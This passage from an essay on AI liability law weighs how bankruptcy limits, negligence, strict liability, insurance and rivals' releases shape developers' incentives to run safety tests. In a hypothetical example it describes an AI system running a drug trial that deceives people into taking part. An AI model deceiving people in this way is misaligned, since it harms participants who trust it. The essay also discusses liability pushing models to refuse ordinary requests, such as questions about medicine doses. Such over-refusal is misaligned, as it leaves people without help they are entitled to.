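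## Who bears the cost of testing, and who gains from not testing

Whether a test is too expensive depends on whose costs we count and whose potential losses we weigh against them. If a three-week test lets a rival launch first, the developer loses customers, but the public loses much less because those customers still get a model. If the developer skips the test and misses a danger, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision.

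The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI launched GPT-4o early, in May 2024, to beat Google by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on mental health. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites several other suits against the company that make similar allegations.

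### A company's losses stop at its assets

Suppose a company with €50 billion in assets plans to release a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a €500 billion disaster. The expected harm is €500 million. But nobody can collect more than the company has, so the company's expected loss is at most €50 million. A €100 million testing programme that halved the risk would prevent €250 million in expected harm but save the company only €25 million. A company that considered only its own finances would not run it. It would also pay nothing for a safeguard that limited the disaster to €100 billion, because it would go bankrupt either way.

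Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, gives a company no financial reason to take proper care against harms larger than its own worth. They add that judges sometimes limit liability they consider enormous or indeterminate, which further reduces the most a company could have to pay.

The ceiling also changes the answer in the hypothetical decision about a €2 million biological test. If 1% of attacks kill 10 million people, the test prevents €7.9 million in expected harm and costs €2.98 million, including false alarms. But a developer with €50 billion would already lose everything it owned after an ordinary attack that killed 10,000 people, and a worse attack would cost it nothing more. The test is therefore worth only €0.72 million to the developer, even if victims are certain to win in court. Limited assets have the same effect as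 the caps on losses that economists propose, but nobody has to justify the level of the cap.

The legal standard of care has no such limit. The Hand formula counts the whole injury as the loss, so a court could find a company negligent for skipping a test that made no financial sense for it to run. But the company has less reason to meet the standard.

### Negligence or strict liability?

Most scholars who write about AI liability want something stricter than negligence, such as strict liability, which applies even to careful developers. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends negligence, mainly because general-purpose models bring large benefits that developers are never paid for. In one example, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet. A strictly liable developer would pay for the theft but earn little from the good that honest students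 did with the same lessons. The developer might then make the model refuse far too often, for instance when people ask about safe doses of a common medicine.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, favours making developers pay for the harms and having governments subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not affect decisions about particular abilities. Even a heavily subsidised developer would still gain by blocking a useful answer that might lead to a lawsuit.

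Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better when a company could go bankrupt. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose between three safety programmes. The table adds the price of each programme to the expected loss that remains, in millions of dollars:

| Programme and price | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to everyone | Cost to the company under strict liability | Under negligence, if "advanced" is careful enough | Under negligence, if only "comprehensive" is |
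|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a company under strict liability would choose the basic one. Moving up to the advanced programme would cost it $40 million more and cut its expected liability by only $25 million. Under a negligence rule, the company would pay for the advanced programme if courts considered that careful enough, because the extra $40 million would then remove its liability altogether.

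But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the company would go back to the basic one and risk bankruptcy. A negligence rule therefore encourages moderately expensive precautions but not the most expensive ones. Ramakrishnan accepts that neither rule gives developers enough reason to prevent harms this large.

The threat of bankruptcy can make a company more reckless. Suppose a company with €50 billion expects to lose a €60 billion lawsuit, which would leave its shareholders with nothing. A rushed release with a 30% chance of earning €20 billion would give the shareholders a 30% chance of keeping €10 billion. If the release also carried a 10% chance of a disaster costing €100 billion, they would have nothing more to lose. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection. The company's owners would have the most to gain from hurrying at the same time as its testers were asking for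 more time.

### How liability can discourage testing

If a company's test finds a danger and the company releases the model anyway, injured people can use the results to show that the model could cause such harm and that the company knew. That can expose the company to punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, on top of compensation. In the invented biological test, six out of seven alarms are false, so a developer will sometimes have ordinary reasons to override one. If the alarm it overrides turns out to be right, the best evidence against the developer is its own report, which wouldn't exist if it had never run the test.

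Makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive. Ramakrishnan thinks it is worse for AI, because regulators often require makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods to test or report dangers, while American AI developers face much weaker rules. The incentive also does more damage in AI, since AI companies employ most of the people who could discover risks that nobody yet understands well.

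The fear of being found negligent for not testing gives developers a reason to test. But a claimant must normally prove that the missing test would have prevented the injury, and nobody knows what it would have found. Weil sees this as a reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. If courts applied this reasoning to AI, uncertainty about what a skipped test would have found would count against the developer that skipped it.

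Strict liability would not solve the problem. Companies would still risk punitive damages for dangers they knew about, and they would have a strong reason to avoid evidence connecting their models to injuries. A company has logs of how people use a model that runs on its own computers, but not of how they use one they download, so a developer worried about lawsuits might prefer the downloadable release even though it is more dangerous. Under negligence, a court could at least count that choice against the developer.

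Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making developers pay extra damages if they hurt someone without having taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. Directors could also become personally liable for a catastrophe if they had not hired independent evaluators. Directors have even less money than their companies, but the risk of personal ruin might still make them more careful. Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties would be enough and wants officials or independent experts to check developers' testing before anyone is harmed. In 2024 Ramakrishnan thought detailed regulation might be premature, but dangerous abilities have since begun to emerge.

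This conclusion is hard to avoid for the largest harms. A duty to test before release, like the one in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, applies no matter how little the company has to lose.

### Weil's case for charging for near misses

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts ask overly narrow questions in negligence cases. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. A developer that had run all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. In Weil's view, strict liability would give developers a reason to invent better precautions, because following established practice would no longer shield them from liability.

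Ramakrishnan disputes the first point. Courts can treat the release itself as careless, as Pennsylvania's highest court accepted in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) for drugs too harmful for anyone to use. Weil's second point seems stronger, because a court hearing a negligence claim will rarely blame a company for failing to invent a test, even though it can blame one for omitting a test that exists.

Because a catastrophe could bankrupt the company responsible before it had paid for all the harm, Weil proposes charging companies for the risk of a catastrophe when something smaller goes wrong. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, for which compensation totals $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion.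 Each of the 100 would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

American courts would resist this. They normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the compensation, which in the example is a ratio of 200 to 1. Weil thinks that state courts have the power to change these rules, but that a legislature could announce the new rules before the first case. A jury would also have to estimate the 0.2%. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates with less evidence, since they decide before the system has failed.

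The size of the award also depends on how often a near miss happens. The $2 billion award would cover the whole risk only if every such deployment led to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion. In the earlier example of a €500 billion disaster, 1,000 near misses for every disaster would mean awards of €500 million each, which a company with €50 billion could pay. With only ten near misses per disaster, each award would have to be €50 billion, which is everything the company owns. Weil accepts that the method fails when warnings are rare, and an engineered pandemic might come with no warning.

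Weil would therefore also require developers to buy insurance, with coverage that increases with their models' dangerous abilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer that the model was safe enough or raised the money to cover itself. Developers would then need good test results to get an affordable policy. But an insurer can go bankrupt too, and would have no more reason than the developer to care about losses beyond what it could pay.

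The American nuclear industry has a version of this arrangement. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to carry insurance and caps their liability. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that the cap does not limit the harm itself, but they think a similar bargain could encourage AI developers to adopt strict safety standards. Weil opposes a cap for AI because, unlike with reactors, nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable model safe. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, propose different rules for different kinds of AI harm, and would consider what insurance is available when deciding how much liability is reasonable.

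### May a small developer test less?

A €2 million test is a trivial expense for a company with €10 billion in yearly sales, but it equals a fifth of yearly sales for a company with €10 million. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden of a test relative to the developer's size and capacity. The EU's Code of Practice lets small and medium-sized firms comply in simpler ways, for example in reporting.

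A test that a company can't afford amounts to a ban, and enough such tests would leave the market to a few large companies. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) reports a related argument from the legal scholar Kevin Frazier that different liability rules in each American state would put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

But a virus that someone built with a small company's model would kill as many people as one built with a large company's. The small company also has less to lose. In the invented case, a developer with only €50 million in assets would spend €2 million on the test to reduce its own expected losses by €720. If regulators exempted small companies from testing, they would be exempting those with the least reason to test voluntarily.

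Having few users is a better reason for a developer to do less of some kinds of testing. If an agent does a thousandth as much work as its rival and mistakenly deletes records at the same rate, it will delete a thousandth as many, so its developer can reasonably accept a less precise estimate of that rate. But one determined user is enough to misuse a model that can help build a weapon, and attackers can look for the developer with the weakest safeguards, so a small developer should test for that ability as thoroughly as a large one.

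Nearly all companies that build frontier models today can afford safety testing, because training one of these models costs hundreds of millions of dollars. As algorithms improve, smaller companies will be able to build equally dangerous models. The main duties under California and New York law will still not apply to companies below the revenue threshold, however capable their models are.

### Shared and publicly funded tests

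Regulators could instead keep the test and help developers cover its cost. Much of the cost of a test is in building it. A public body can pay for that part, as the UK AI Security Institute did for its Zero Energy network, or developers can split it. If ten developers split the cost of a $2.9 million biology question set equally, each would pay $290,000.

Companies underinvest in safety research because everyone benefits from it and the company that pays captures little of the gain. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies, and Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* adds a safety fund that would receive part of any punitive damages. Such a fund would get no money until a model had hurt someone. A yearly levy would be steadier, and the companies that profit from the models would still pay. For developers with combined sales of €100 billion, a €100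 million fund would cost 0.1% of sales.

Shared tests have drawbacks. If the questions leak, developers can train their models on them, and high scores will mean less. If every company relies on the same test, they will all miss the dangers it misses. Some results can't be shared because a laboratory trial of one model provides little evidence about a much stronger one, although companies could share the laboratory, methods and trained staff. Mougan and colleagues want researchers who develop evaluations to document how burdensome and effective those evaluations are. This would help a public body decide which ones to build.

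### When a rival has already released a similar model

Companies also compare their own risk with the risk others have already created. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause, under which the company would acknowledge the overall risk and urge the American government to act.

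These clauses rest on marginal risk, the amount that one more model adds to the danger. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a one in 1,000 chance of a major attack each year. A second model of equal ability might raise that chance by only 5%, or one in 20,000, because most people who would misuse it could already use the first. Safeguards on the second model would then prevent little harm but could still block legitimate biologists and security engineers. Ramakrishnan makes the related argument that once attackers have hacking tools, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers. This argument may soon matter a good deal, since Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match his company's strongest hacking model within a year and a half.

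But every company can make the same argument. If ten developers offer similar unprotected models, removing any one changes very little. Each can truthfully call its contribution negligible, although together they are responsible for the whole risk. If all ten restored their safeguards, the risk might fall from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, but none would gain much by going first. The first developer to release an unprotected model cannot use the argument, but it may release the model anyway because it is careless or has misjudged the model, and the least careful company would then set the standard for the rest.

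OpenAI's conditions slow this process but don't stop it. A company that blocks 10% of dangerous requests has stronger safeguards than a rival that blocks none. "Comparable" is also vague. If each company in turn released a model 5% more capable than the last and called it comparable, the tenth would be about 55% more capable than the first. The argument for matching a rival's weaker safeguards is strongest when the rival's weights are available for download, because nobody can recall them. A rival that runs its model on its own computers could soon add safeguards, and the company that had copied its earlier laxity would become the main source of danger.

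The clauses concern safeguards, but they also affect testing. If a developer would match a rival's unprotected release whatever its own tests found, those tests could not prevent any harm. But to use such a clause honestly, the developer would have to test both its own model and the rival's, because similar scores on a public benchmark do not show that the models would be equally useful to an attacker.

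Ramakrishnan suggests a rule that would have the opposite effect. If a developer caused a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that at least one comparable developer used, and the omission plausibly made the difference, the developer would face penalties and its directors would be personally liable. The most careful company would then set the standard. The rule might also tempt companies to agree quietly not to adopt an expensive test, since none would be liable for omitting it until one of them used it.
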